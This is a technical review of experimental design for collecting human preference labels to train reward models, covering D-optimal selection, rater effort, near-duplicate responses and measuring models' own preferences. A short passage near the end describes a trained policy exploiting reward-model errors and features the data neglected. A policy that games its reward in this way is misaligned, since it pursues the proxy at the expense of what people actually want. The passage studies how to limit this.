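PRISM is a collection of conversations in which people from different backgrounds scored language models' responses. Liu and colleagues turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons, treating the higher-scored response as the preferred one. They grouped the raters into 14 clusters and the questions into 22 topics, and used Gemma-7b-it, a small open model, to compute 3,072 features for each response. Each method could select 5,000 labels for training a reward model.

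Each reward model then selected one of the two to four responses available for each question, to test whether it led to better decisions. With batches of 50, the responses selected after choosing both comparisons and raters had an average human score of 69.7, compared with 68.7 after random choice. With batches of 100, the advantage fell to half a point. Both differences are statistically significant but small.

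On PRISM, choosing only the comparisons did worse than random choice at both batch sizes. The advantage therefore depended on choosing raters, although choosing comparisons seems to have helped once the raters were well chosen. In the simulation, by contrast, most of the advantage came from choosing comparisons. One possible reason for the difference is that 5,000 labels are few for 3,072 weights.

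The test also provides little evidence about sending a comparison to a different rater, because each PRISM record contains only one person's preference. The algorithm also requires estimates of each group's consistency, which Liu and colleagues obtained from preference data before selection began. A developer without such data would have to collect some first.

The gains were larger on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. With batches of 50, choosing both comparisons and raters averaged 87% accuracy on three sets of general instructions, compared with 77% for random choice. On six sets of programming problems, the averages were 59% and 55%, and guessing would give 50%.

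More accurate weight estimates don't automatically lead to better responses. In another simulation by Liu and colleagues, the estimates improved as labels accumulated, but a policy that always picked the response with the highest estimated reward kept falling short by the same amount. When they subtracted a penalty for uncertainty from the estimated reward, the shortfall shrank towards zero. They calculated this penalty from the same information matrix used to select the comparisons.

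### Tests with other selection rules

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They computed features with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The rules included entropy, maximum difference, the linear approximation and two versions of D-optimality. One version maximizes the determinant of the new batch's information matrix, and the other also includes the information from earlier labels.

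Their reward model is a small neural network with three hidden layers, so the score isn't a weighted sum of its input features. It is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so they apply the D-optimal rule to those. They retrain the whole network after each batch, which changes these outputs. Liu and colleagues suggest generalizing this by replacing $z$ with the gradient of the score difference with respect to all the network's parameters. For a network with billions of parameters, the information matrix would need drastic simplification. Both approaches treat the reward model as linear near its current estimate, and Liu, Shi and Sun warn in their 2026 survey that researchers haven't fully studied how good such approximations are.

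Reward models learned faster and more steadily with the two D-optimal versions than with the other rules, on both datasets and with all three language models. Shen and colleagues measured how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to the same prompt, and how good its top-ranked response was. They present the results as learning curves from five repetitions rather than as a table, so the saving in labels is hard to quantify. Batches as small as 125 worked better than larger ones.

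In a simpler experiment with two features, entropy selection chose pairs with similar rewards, much as random selection did. Maximum-difference selection repeatedly compared extreme responses with many others. The D-optimal rule chose varied pairs and often compared several responses with the same one. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a star design is never D-optimal for four or more items. That result applies when each item has its own utility, whereas the rewards here depend on a shared set of weights.

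Another reward model, rather than people, provided the labels in the main experiments. This made it practical to test many settings, but the labels don't reflect human raters' lapses or the differences in their preferences. The experiments therefore show that D-optimal selection works when a single scoring function generates all the choices.

#### Comparisons across prompts

A comparison usually involves two responses to the same prompt. Shen and colleagues also let the selection rules pair responses to different prompts, which raised the number of possible pairs from 22,500 to over 12 million. Most rules then produced better reward models from the same number of labels. Entropy selection improved the most, but the D-optimal versions still did best.

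This works only if the respondent can compare responses to different prompts, such as a good recipe and a mediocre legal explanation. A reward model can do this easily because it gives every response a score. But if it was trained only on comparisons within prompts, its training data don't determine how its scores compare across prompts, because adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the training loss. Shen and colleagues measured performance within prompts, so the gain isn't just a side effect of asking the labeller for arbitrary cross-prompt scores. It is less clear whether human raters would give useful answers to cross-prompt questions.

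#### Selection against random choice

Two 2026 studies reached different conclusions about whether selecting comparisons is worthwhile. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) trained reward models on batches of 50 selected comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, then used them to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged the responses. Over 50 repetitions, the paper's method beat five alternatives, including random selection, at all three labelling budgets.

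*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from data selection in direct preference optimization. The experiments used models with up to 7 billion parameters and tested only one selection rule, which picks prompts by entropy and then filters pairs by the difference in reward. The paper attributes the result partly to the strong starting abilities of modern models and to the variety of responses a model generates during training. A selection rule can add little if a random sample already covers the important differences.

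That negative result doesn't directly concern D-optimality, since entropy and reward differences don't measure which weights are still uncertain. But in the PRISM test, random choice also performed about as well as rules that select only comparisons, including a D-optimal one. A developer should therefore include random selection as a baseline.

### Designing before any labels arrive

The sequential methods need labels to come back before they can choose the next batch. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, argue that waiting for each answer is unrealistic with human labellers, and select the whole dataset in advance. The difficulty is that $p(1-p)$ depends on weights that nobody has estimated yet. They leave it out, and choose the share $\pi(z)$ of the questions that goes to each pair by maximizing

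$$\log\det \sum_z \pi(z)\,zz^\top$$

This would be the exact D-optimal design if raters reported a numerical difference in quality with constant noise, as in ordinary linear regression. It is also the utility-neutral design for choices, because $p(1-p)$ is 1/4 for every pair when respondents are indifferent. The problem is easy to solve even for a large pool, since it has no local optima other than the global one.

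The linear approximation exaggerates the value of pairs with very different responses, and how much efficiency this can lose depends on the range of utilities. Scheid and colleagues assume that the feature vectors and the weight vector each have a length of at most 1. Two responses then differ in utility by at most 2, so $p(1-p)$ lies between 0.105 and 0.25, and the linear design has an efficiency of at least 0.105/0.25, or 42%. If utilities can differ by 6, the guaranteed efficiency drops to 1%. These are worst cases, but they are consistent with the econometric examples, where assuming indifference did little harm when preferences were mild and a lot when they were strong.

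Scheid and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on how much worse the chosen response can be than the best one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, both bounds are proportional to $d/\sqrt{T}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ the number of labels. No other selection method could therefore improve this rate in the worst case. But the theorems require at least $d^2$ labels, which is 9.4 million for 3,072 features, so they don't cover a budget of 5,000.

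The same trade-off comes up when respondents compare trajectories, or records of an agent's behavior over time. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, select informative pairs of trajectories in batches so that people can label them in parallel. They also leave out $p(1-p)$, so that the inverse matrix can be updated quickly after each new pair. Their performance guarantee worsens with the square root of $\kappa$, the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 9.5 if utilities differ by at most 2 and 405 if they can differ by 6. They note that keeping $p(1-p)$ in the matrix removes the $\sqrt{\kappa}$ factor from one part of the analysis, but that it returns in the final guarantee. The theory therefore doesn't show how much a more exact design would help in practice.

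### Ranked lists and larger choice sets

Raters can also rank several responses to the same prompt. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, model these rankings with Plackett-Luce and choose which lists of $K$ responses to have ranked. Each list contributes the sum of $zz^\top$ over all its pairs. The researchers choose how often to use each list to maximize the determinant of the total.

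A ranking carries much more information than a single choice. Under the Plackett-Luce model, ranking five responses amounts to choosing the best of five, then of four, three and two. If the respondent is indifferent and every pair of responses differs by the same amount, these choices provide as much information as 1.6, 1.5, 1.33 and 1 pairwise comparisons, for a total of 5.4. The respondent reads two and a half times as many responses as in one pairwise comparison, so the information per response read more than doubles. This assumes that people order the two worst responses as carefully as they pick the best.

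Mukherjee and colleagues extend the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem to lists. They show that the D-optimal design over lists also minimizes the largest total prediction variance for any list, where the total is summed over all pairs in the list. An optimal design never needs more than $d(d+1)/2$ different lists, however large the pool is. Because these results leave out the choice probabilities, they are exact for the linear approximation, and the guarantee for actual rankings is looser by a constant factor. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a more adaptive design on pairs and saw no benefit, in contrast to the simulation by Liu and colleagues. This difference suggests that the value of estimating $p(1-p)$ varies a good deal with the data.

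The experiments measured how many pairs of responses the fitted model put in the wrong order. On 2,000 questions from the Nectar dataset, with five answers each and 100 features, the design needed 150 rankings to match the best alternative's result with 500. On 2,000 Anthropic questions, with two answers each and 36 features, it needed 300 comparisons instead of 1,000. In an artificial example with lists of four, it needed 60 rankings instead of 100.

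A Plackett-Luce model generated the responses in all of these experiments. For the two real datasets, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the model's weights to the recorded preferences, then simulated new rankings from it. The savings therefore show what the design can do if the choice model is correct. Mukherjee and colleagues also used random projections to reduce each text to a handful of numbers, so these problems are much smaller than training a reward model with thousands of features.

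#### Choosing one of four

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2025) presents a method for learning one user's taste from few questions. In each question, the user chooses the best of four images. The method designs four random processes for writing image prompts, so that the resulting images are informative when shown together, rather than selecting images from a fixed pool.

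They use the logit model and replace each of the four unknown choice probabilities with 1/4, which they justify by averaging over a prior with no information about the user's taste. But the information depends on products of probabilities, and the average of a product isn't the product of the averages. For a pair, the average of $p$ may be 1/2 while the average of $p(1-p)$ is below 1/4, especially when the options are far apart. The substitution therefore overstates the value of comparing very different options, just as the linear approximation does for pairs.

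In the main test, Schacht and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini in place of a user, gave it one of ten styles, such as "watercolor" or "noir", and asked which of four images fitted the style best. The fitted model predicted about 60% of its choices on new questions, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy stayed near 60% even when training sessions, each with six choices, were cut from 50 to 10, but it declined when the questions were random. The test covers an AI system's judgments about a described style, not a person's own taste.

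Choices from larger sets can also train a language model directly. *Beyond Pairwise* derives a training loss for such choices from the logit model with independent Gumbel noise. The loss is the negative logarithm of the winner's softmax probability, and it reduces to the usual pairwise loss when there are two responses.

#### Testing a reward model on more than two responses

Developers often use reward models to pick the best of many responses, so a test that compares only two can be misleading. In a best-of-four benchmark, a reward model scores one good response and three worse ones. It passes if the good response gets the highest score, which would happen a quarter of the time by chance.

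The pass rate depends on how the reward model's errors are correlated, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose the good response outscores any single worse one 80% of the time. If the errors in the four scores are independent and normal with equal variances, it outscores all three worse responses 61% of the time. But if the three worse responses share a flaw that the reward model misjudges in the same way, their errors are correlated, as in the red bus and blue bus problem, and the pass rate can approach 80%. Two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy could differ by almost 20 percentage points on the four-way test.

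The tests above that use best-of-$N$ selection, with $N$ from 2 to 500, measure the quality of the winner instead of a pass rate. That is closer to how developers use reward models, and it doesn't penalize a model for confusing two equally good responses. But when another reward model judges the winner, any bias the two models share will go unnoticed.

### Which methods assume independent utilities

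All of the D-optimal methods above use the logit model or its extension to rankings, and so assume independent utilities:

| Method | Options per question | Choice model | How the design handles unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2 | Bradley-Terry, with a consistency for each rater and topic | Estimates them again after each batch |
| Shen and colleagues | 2 | Bradley-Terry | Estimates them again after each batch |
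| Scheid and colleagues | 2 | Bradley-Terry | Leaves them out |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | 2 trajectories | Bradley-Terry | Leaves them out |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | 2 to 5, ranked | Plackett-Luce | Leaves them out |
| Schacht and colleagues | 4 | Logit | Sets each to 1/4 |

The assumption matters for pairs because it gives a comparison between two nearly identical responses the same noise as a comparison between two completely different ones. Liu and colleagues let the noise vary with the rater and the topic, but not with how similar the responses are.

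Cherapanamjeri and colleagues model correlated utilities in reward learning. Their algorithm chooses which triples to ask about so that it can estimate every correlation, but it doesn't maximize a determinant. It also gives each option its own utility, so it can't use features to predict the utility of a new response.

Two papers from 2026 also go beyond the standard approach. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* studies how many full or partial rankings a learner needs to recover the order of a fixed set of items, for a family of random utility models that includes Plackett-Luce. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* selects each question by the expected increase in the logarithm of a determinant. According to the paper, this isn't classical D-optimality, because the rule looks only one question ahead and maximizes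 the expected increase, not the determinant itself.

The correlations between similar options in a Gaussian process describe the analyst's uncertainty. An analyst who learns that a rater likes one short poem will expect the rater to like another. The correlations in the probit model describe the respondent's choices, and would remain even if the analyst knew every mean utility exactly. Modelling the analyst's uncertainty with a Gaussian process therefore doesn't account for them.

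The formulas from the earlier sections suggest what a correlated-utility version of the selection rule could look like for pairs. Suppose the weights vary between choices with covariance matrix $\Omega$, and each response also has independent noise with variance $s_0^2$. When the two responses are about equally likely to win, the score for a candidate pair becomes

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{z^\top M^{-1}z}{2s_0^2+z^\top\Omega z}$$

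The denominator grows with the difference between the responses, so making a pair more different eventually stops adding information. The linear approximation has no such limit. The new rule would favour features whose weights are uncertain but on which raters agree, and it could accept pairs that differ in only a few features.

None of the methods in the table uses this score, and $\Omega$ would be hard to obtain. In the PRISM test, $\Omega$ would have added at least 3,072 unknown variances to the 3,072 mean weights already being estimated from the 5,000 labels.

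## Where human feedback departs from the econometric setting

Economists developed choice experiments for options such as train tickets and medical treatments. The designer picks a few attributes, sets their levels, and shows them to the respondent. None of these steps quite applies when people compare a language model's answers. Three other assumptions are doubtful: that the options are distinct, that respondents put the same effort into every question, and that the goal is to estimate the parameters precisely.

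### Setting the attributes of a text

Asking a language model for a shorter answer will probably also remove some detail, and may change the tone.

A designer can come closest to changing one attribute at a time with a controlled edit, which changes one input to the writing process and keeps the others fixed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but for only one could it read stored facts about the person, such as their occupation and recent events. The experimenters also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to use these memories. With conservative instructions, people preferred the answer with memory 43% of the time and the answer without it 41% of the time. With aggressive instructions, the figures were 35% and 49%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

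This experiment measures the effect of giving the model access to memories. It doesn't directly measure the value of any one attribute of the text, because the two answers could also differ in length, format and quality. The researchers had to measure those differences after the model wrote the answers. They had a language model screen 100 candidate pairs per person and kept the 15 in which memory made the most substantial difference, so the percentages don't describe typical questions.

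Imperfect control makes a design less efficient. Suppose a designer wants separate weights for length and detail, but the differences in length and detail have a correlation of $r$ across the pairs. With both differences on a standard scale and an indifferent respondent, the information matrix is proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & r\\ r & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant to $1-r^2$. If $r=0.9$, the design is 44% efficient, and each weight has 5.3 times the variance it would have if the differences were uncorrelated. If longer answers always contain proportionally more detail, no number of labels can separate the two weights. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, give a similar warning about surveys: ruling out too many combinations of attributes can make the parameters impossible to estimate, however large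 the sample.

The best remedy is to ask the model for unusual combinations too, such as long answers with little detail and short answers with a lot. The designer can then measure what the model wrote and choose pairs using those measurements instead of the instructions. Some combinations will still be rare or unnatural, and raters' opinions of a padded answer may not help much in judging normal ones.

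### Thousands of features that change during training

Most choice experiments use few attributes because people can only weigh a few at once. *A comparison of partial profile designs for discrete choice experiments* (Kessels, Jones and Goos, 2012) cites estimates of four to seven attributes. *An integrated algorithm for the optimal design of stated choice experiments* (Palhazi Cuervo, Kessels and colleagues, 2015) describes a commuting study that went from eight attributes to five after people in the pilot found the task too burdensome.

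Reward models are much larger than the models used in choice experiments. Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey lists 768 features for the small version of GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. The information matrix has 210 distinct entries for a choice experiment with 20 weights and 75.5 million for a reward model with 12,288 weights.

Having more features makes choosing pairs harder for the designer, but it doesn't make the comparison harder for the rater, who sees only the text. The designer's task is especially hard because training usually changes the features too, so a pair chosen because its features differed a lot may become less informative. Recomputing the features after each batch of labels, as Shen and colleagues did, limits this problem but doesn't remove it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the linear model with fixed features as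 a special case that is convenient to analyse.

More features don't always help. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable prediction loss into two parts. One part arises when the features are too coarse to distinguish responses that raters value differently. The other arises when the raters' combined preferences don't fit any single score.

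In an example from Dong and colleagues, raters prefer response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 3 to response 1, each two-thirds of the time. If responses 1 and 3 have identical features, the model has to predict an even split between them, although raters choose response 3 two-thirds of the time. If the features distinguish all three responses, the model still can't fit the choices, because score differences must add up to zero around the loop and the observed log odds add up to $3\ln 2$, or 2.08. Finer features can therefore reveal disagreements that a single score can't represent. In experiments with jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. Dong and colleagues also show that training the features and the score together doesn't guarantee finding that number.

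For a narrow question, a developer can go back to using a few features. The memory researchers had a language model read labelled comparisons and propose features that might explain people's choices. In one run, the model proposed about 50 features and merged them into 12. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression with one weight per feature. On 291 clear preferences from people whose data it hadn't used for training, the method predicted 73% correctly, compared with 60% for a language model judge and an average of 59% for existing reward models.

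Classical design methods can easily handle 12 weights. But the developer needs some labelled comparisons before knowing which features to design for, and the design won't measure any feature the developer leaves out.

### Deciding what two responses share

A correlated-utility design requires knowing which attributes two options share. A survey about phones lists these attributes, but for written answers the designer has to infer them, either by assigning labels such as "formal" or by using an embedding, a feature vector designed so that similar texts are usually close together.

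Neither method directly measures how utilities vary together. Suppose two answers are identical except that one ends with a joke. Most embeddings would place them close together, which suggests highly correlated utilities. But if raters strongly disagree about jokes, the difference in utility will vary a lot between raters. Conversely, two explanations may look different on the page but seem interchangeable to every rater.

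A designer can test a proposed measure of similarity before relying on it. Let $D$ be the distance between two responses and $\Delta V$ the difference in their mean utilities, and suppose that

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2)=\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta V}{\sqrt{a+bD^2}}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the noise present in every comparison, and $b$ sets how much the noise grows with distance. If $b$ is zero, we cannot use distance to infer which utilities vary together.

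For example, suppose two pairs both have a mean difference of 0.5, but the noise variance is 0.5 for the similar pair and 1.5 for the dissimilar one. The better response wins 76% of the time in the similar pair and 66% in the dissimilar one. About 160 comparisons of each kind would separate these rates by two standard errors. The test depends on estimating the mean differences correctly, because an error in those could look like an effect of distance.

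Controlled edits, which change one passage of an answer and keep the rest word for word, can simplify the problem because both options then share most of their text. The changed passage may still affect how raters interpret the shared text, for example by contradicting it.

### Clusters of near-copies

The designer of a product survey decides how many similar options to include, but in a pool of generated answers, the number of similar answers depends on the language model. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's answers to a prompt often cluster around a few types, so the same basic answer may appear many times with different wording, order or length.

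In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that these near-copies can change what a reward model learns, even with unlimited data. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a sufficiently close copy of a response has an arbitrarily small effect on the rewards of the existing responses, and the copy gets nearly the same reward as the original. The standard Bradley-Terry method doesn't have this property when raters disagree.

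Their proof uses three groups of raters, each with its own Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the groups' utilities and each response's average win rate against the others.

| Response | Utility for 40% of raters | Utility for 30% | Utility for the other 30% | Average win rate | Average win rate after copying C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 | **54.5%** | 51.4% |
| B | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 | 50.0% | **54.6%** |
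| C | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 45.5% | 47.0% |

When every response has its own reward and every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry method ranks responses by average win rate. B beats C 64% of the time, but A beats C only 45%. Adding a copy of C therefore raises B's average win rate relative to A's. This moves B into first place, even though nobody's preferences have changed and A still has the highest mean utility.

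#### Reweighting the comparisons

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. Imagine every possible response as a point in a space. The weight $w(y)$ of a response is the share of that space for which $y$ is the nearest response in the dataset. The reward model then minimizes

$$-\sum_{y\ne y'}w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)$$

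plus a small penalty on large rewards. A near-copy takes most of its weight from the original, so the cluster as a whole gains little.

For example, if the space is a square and the dataset contains responses at three of its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the third changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its near-copy have a combined weight of 0.42. The near-copy has more of this weight because it lies slightly further from the corner and is the nearest response to more of the square.

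Procaccia and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of rater who valued food, art and romance differently. With the standard method, descriptions that mentioned romance had the highest average reward, but after near-copies were added, those that mentioned art did. With the weighted method, the averages hardly changed. The test used one prompt and simulated raters, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

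The weights also depend on the embedding, the distance measure and the boundaries of the space. Halpern and colleagues point out that the method replaces the problem of finding duplicates with that of deciding when two responses count as close.

#### Why this is not the red-bus problem

In the red-bus problem, similar options appear in the same choice set, and the logit model wrongly predicts how the respondent will choose among them. This can happen even with a single respondent. In the clone problem, each question has only two options and the copies need not appear together, but the raters must have different preferences. If all raters followed the same Bradley-Terry model, adding a copy would leave the fitted rewards unchanged, apart from the effect of the penalty.

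Allowing correlated utilities wouldn't explain the cycle in the table either. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A 55% of the time. Under any correlated probit model, the option with the higher mean utility in a pair is chosen more than half the time, so majority preferences can't form a cycle.

D-optimal selection might help with duplicate responses when rewards depend on features. An exact copy has the same features as the original, so it adds no new feature differences, and the best achievable information matrix stays the same however many copies the pool contains. Random selection would use a frequently copied answer more often. However, the D-optimal rule tends to favour responses with extreme features, so the resulting reward would still depend on which comparisons the developer selects.

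### How much effort raters make

The noise in a choice depends partly on how carefully people read, which the information formulas ignore, and some questions take longer than others.

#### More options at once

In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked errors in machine translations and scored each translation from 0 to 100. Each screen showed one to four translations of the same text. The table gives the average times and the average differences between scores for the same translation. The third column is the second multiplied by the number of translations shown.

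| Translations shown | Seconds per translated paragraph | Seconds for the set | Difference between two raters | Difference between one rater's repeated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 78 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55 | 111 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 54 | 161 | **17.0** | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59 | 237 | 19.0 | **8.4** |

Translators took 45% longer to score three translations than two, close to the 50% increase expected from the amount of text, and were no less consistent. A triple is therefore worth the extra time if it gives at least 1.45 times as much information as a pair. With three two-level attributes, indifferent respondents and no length attribute, the best triple meets this threshold if shared attributes cancel, but not if utilities are independent. This is only a rough guide because the translators scored every option, whereas a rater choosing a favourite might stop reading the weaker ones.

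Consumer research also finds that larger sets have benefits and drawbacks. In *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, Weng, Morrison and colleagues compared sets that offered the status quo plus one, two or three alternatives. With more alternatives, one was more likely to suit the respondent, but the choice was more complex. Estimates of economic benefit didn't differ significantly between set sizes.

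#### Close comparisons

Ten participants in the memory study repeated some of their comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer again in 74% of the 46 comparisons where they had originally called it much better, and in 59% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors.

Because of this inconsistency, the researchers tested their reward model only on the clear preferences. D-optimal design often selects close comparisons instead, since they can be very informative if raters are careful. Dropping the slight preferences also selects data by how people answered, which can make preferences look stronger than they are.

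Much of the disagreement about close pairs may be over whether either answer is better. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged the same 120 pairs of answers and could declare a tie. In 63% of the cases where their verdicts differed, one called a tie and another picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they usually agreed. Allowing ties is therefore a sensible remedy, because a tie indicates that the utilities are close, while a forced choice may just record a guess.

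Difficult questions can also take longer. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three people made each of a set of educational scoring decisions. Decisions that split the group took nearly one standard deviation longer than unanimous ones. *MM-RLHF* (2025) reports an average of six minutes to assess a question with long responses. If $t$ is the expected time for a comparison, a designer who pays by the hour should therefore choose the pair with the largest value of

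$$\frac{p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z}{t}$$

Response times can also help estimate utilities. Halpern and colleagues mention research that uses response times to measure how strong a preference is, which the choice alone doesn't reveal.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that raters often skip the end of a response, especially one they go on to reject. A warning in the last paragraph may therefore have little effect on their choice, even if they would have cared about it. The study didn't find more disagreement when raters read less, so agreement between raters doesn't show that they read everything. The paper suggests asking raters questions about the later parts of both responses.

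#### Keeping most attributes the same

Efficient questions can be difficult to answer. According to *A Comparison of Ordered Categorical versus Discrete Choices*, the standard principles of D-efficient design include giving the options few attribute levels in common and making them similarly attractive. Both make choosing harder. Louviere, Islam and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* with 44 experiments on two kinds of product. Respondents were less consistent when the design was more efficient, regardless of the number of attributes.

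A partial-profile design makes each question easier by holding some attributes constant, and it rotates which attributes vary from question to question. Kessels and colleagues describe a study of software displays in which three of seven attributes varied in each question. Seven questions are enough for every attribute to vary three times and every pair of attributes to vary together once.

Holding attributes constant also prevents one attribute from deciding every choice. If a respondent always takes the cheaper option, only questions with equal prices reveal anything about their other preferences. Palhazi Cuervo and colleagues improved on earlier methods by choosing which attributes to hold constant at the same time as the levels of the others, so an attribute whose weight is very uncertain can vary more often.

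Jonker and colleagues tested partial profiles in a randomized experiment with 3,320 people, who chose between health states described by five attributes. The states in each question differed on all five attributes for some groups and on only two for others. Some groups also saw colours showing how severe each problem was, or highlighting that marked the differences. Consistency here means the size of the utilities relative to the noise.

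| Attributes that differ | Presentation | Consistency relative to the first group | Dropout during the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Plain | – | 13.7% |
| 5 | Coloured | About the same | 9.8% |
| 2 | Plain | +33% | 9.6% |
| 2 | Highlighted differences | +64% | 8.2% |
| 2 | Coloured | +67% | 7.3% |

We can roughly compare this gain with the information lost by varying fewer attributes. For an indifferent respondent with constant noise, varying two attributes instead of five gives 40% as much information. A 33% rise in consistency multiplies the information by $1.33^2$, or about 1.8, which brings the total to 71% of the five-attribute level. With highlighting or colours, the total is about 110%. In this approximation, partial profiles gave more information than varying all five attributes only when the presentation also made the differences easy to see.

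If shared attributes cancel completely, as in Model II, consistency should rise by 58% when only two of five attributes differ. Model I predicts no change. Without highlighting, the result fell between these predictions. Highlighting raised consistency further without changing what the options shared, so at least part of the effect comes from how easily people can find the differences. The experiment can't show how much comes from cancelling.

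Partial profiles also seem to make people consider more attributes. *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance* reports that respondents considered an average of two of the five attributes in the basic version, and four when the questions had both shared levels and colour coding. Kessels and colleagues note that Louviere disputes the idea that complex questions overwhelm people, since shoppers routinely choose among many products with many attributes.

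For written answers, the equivalent is to edit two or three properties, leave the rest of the text unchanged and highlight the edits. The designer would also know exactly which text the options share. However, highlighting could change the preferences being measured. In the health experiment, it made people give more weight to severe problems and less to moderate ones. A developer could check for this by showing some raters the same pairs without highlighting.

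### From precise weights to a good policy

A developer wants a policy, meaning a language model, that tends to give good responses, so more precise weight estimates help only if they improve those responses.

Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalize to new responses, new prompts, and users other than the sampled raters. Existing reward models were about as accurate as always guessing the more common choice when predicting whether people would prefer answers that used their memories. Such a failure would be hard to detect from the precision of the weights.

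Training can also magnify small errors. In the standard theory, the policy's probability of giving response $y$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ determines how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model scores one of them 0.5 too high. When the policy gives one of the two, it is the overrated one 62% of the time if $\beta=1$ and 99% of the time if $\beta=10$. A smaller $\beta$ corresponds to a larger penalty for departing from the original model. This limits the damage, but also limits how much the policy can improve.

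A D-optimal design measures all the weights, but the policy may depend on only a few. If there are twelve features and each question can vary three of them, a balanced D-optimal design would vary each feature in a quarter of the questions. If the policy will only choose among responses that differ in three particular features, always varying those three would give the same precision about them with a quarter as many questions. V-optimality, which minimizes the average prediction variance, can produce this kind of design if the developer averages over pairs that the policy is likely to produce.

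Training changes what the policy produces. If the policy starts to exploit one of the nine neglected features, the developer will have no data about that feature. D-optimality gives more protection because it limits the largest scaled prediction variance, but this limit applies only to pairs in the original pool. With a linear reward, the standard error of a predicted utility difference is proportional to the size of the feature difference in a given direction, so responses three times as far apart have three times the standard error, even if the reward is still linear that far out.

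The best remedy is to collect comparisons in rounds. After each round of training, the developer samples responses from the new policy, has people compare informative pairs of them, and updates the reward model. These comparisons also test the quality of the policy's own responses, which is the outcome that matters. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from the reward, as Liu and colleagues did in their simulation, makes the policy rely less on weights that the data estimate imprecisely.

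More precise weights won't help if the fitted reward measures the wrong thing. Procaccia and colleagues prove that when raters differ, pairwise choices may not reveal their mean utilities. If every rater gives response B a utility 0.69 higher than response A, A wins a third of the time. A also wins a third of the time if half the raters put B ahead by 6.9 and the other half put A ahead by 0.69. B's average lead is 3.1 in the second case, but the Bradley-Terry estimate is 0.69 in both, however many labels the developer collects. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can, under mild conditions, reveal how many raters of each type there are. A developer can then calculate the mean utilities, or decide to favour responses acceptable to every group.

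## Measuring an AI system's own preferences

Researchers measure a language model's preferences much as they measure a person's, by asking it to choose between options and fitting utilities to its answers. A model's answers cost far less than a person's, so careful design saves less money per question. But these studies can involve hundreds of outcomes and dozens of models, which can require enough questions to make the total cost significant.

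### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models with a method that several recent studies follow. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". In each question, they showed the model two of these outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and averaged over the two orders of presentation. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 1. At 0, a model always gives its most probable answer.

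They then fit an independent probit model in which each outcome has its own mean utility and variance. The paper states that the utilities of any two outcomes are independent. With 500 outcomes, the model has 998 parameters once the level and scale of utility are fixed. Allowing every pair of utilities to be correlated would take 499 means and 124,749 covariance parameters.

The separate variances can reproduce the effect of correlation in simple cases, such as the two buses and the car, but not when there are two groups of similar outcomes. Suppose two outcomes concern money and two concern animals. Each utility has a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group and none between groups. The difference between two utilities then has a variance of 0.4 within a group and 2 across groups. If the utilities were independent, the variances of the two within-group differences would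 have the same total as those of two cross-group differences that cover all four outcomes. But the totals are 0.8 and 4, so no set of independent utilities fits.

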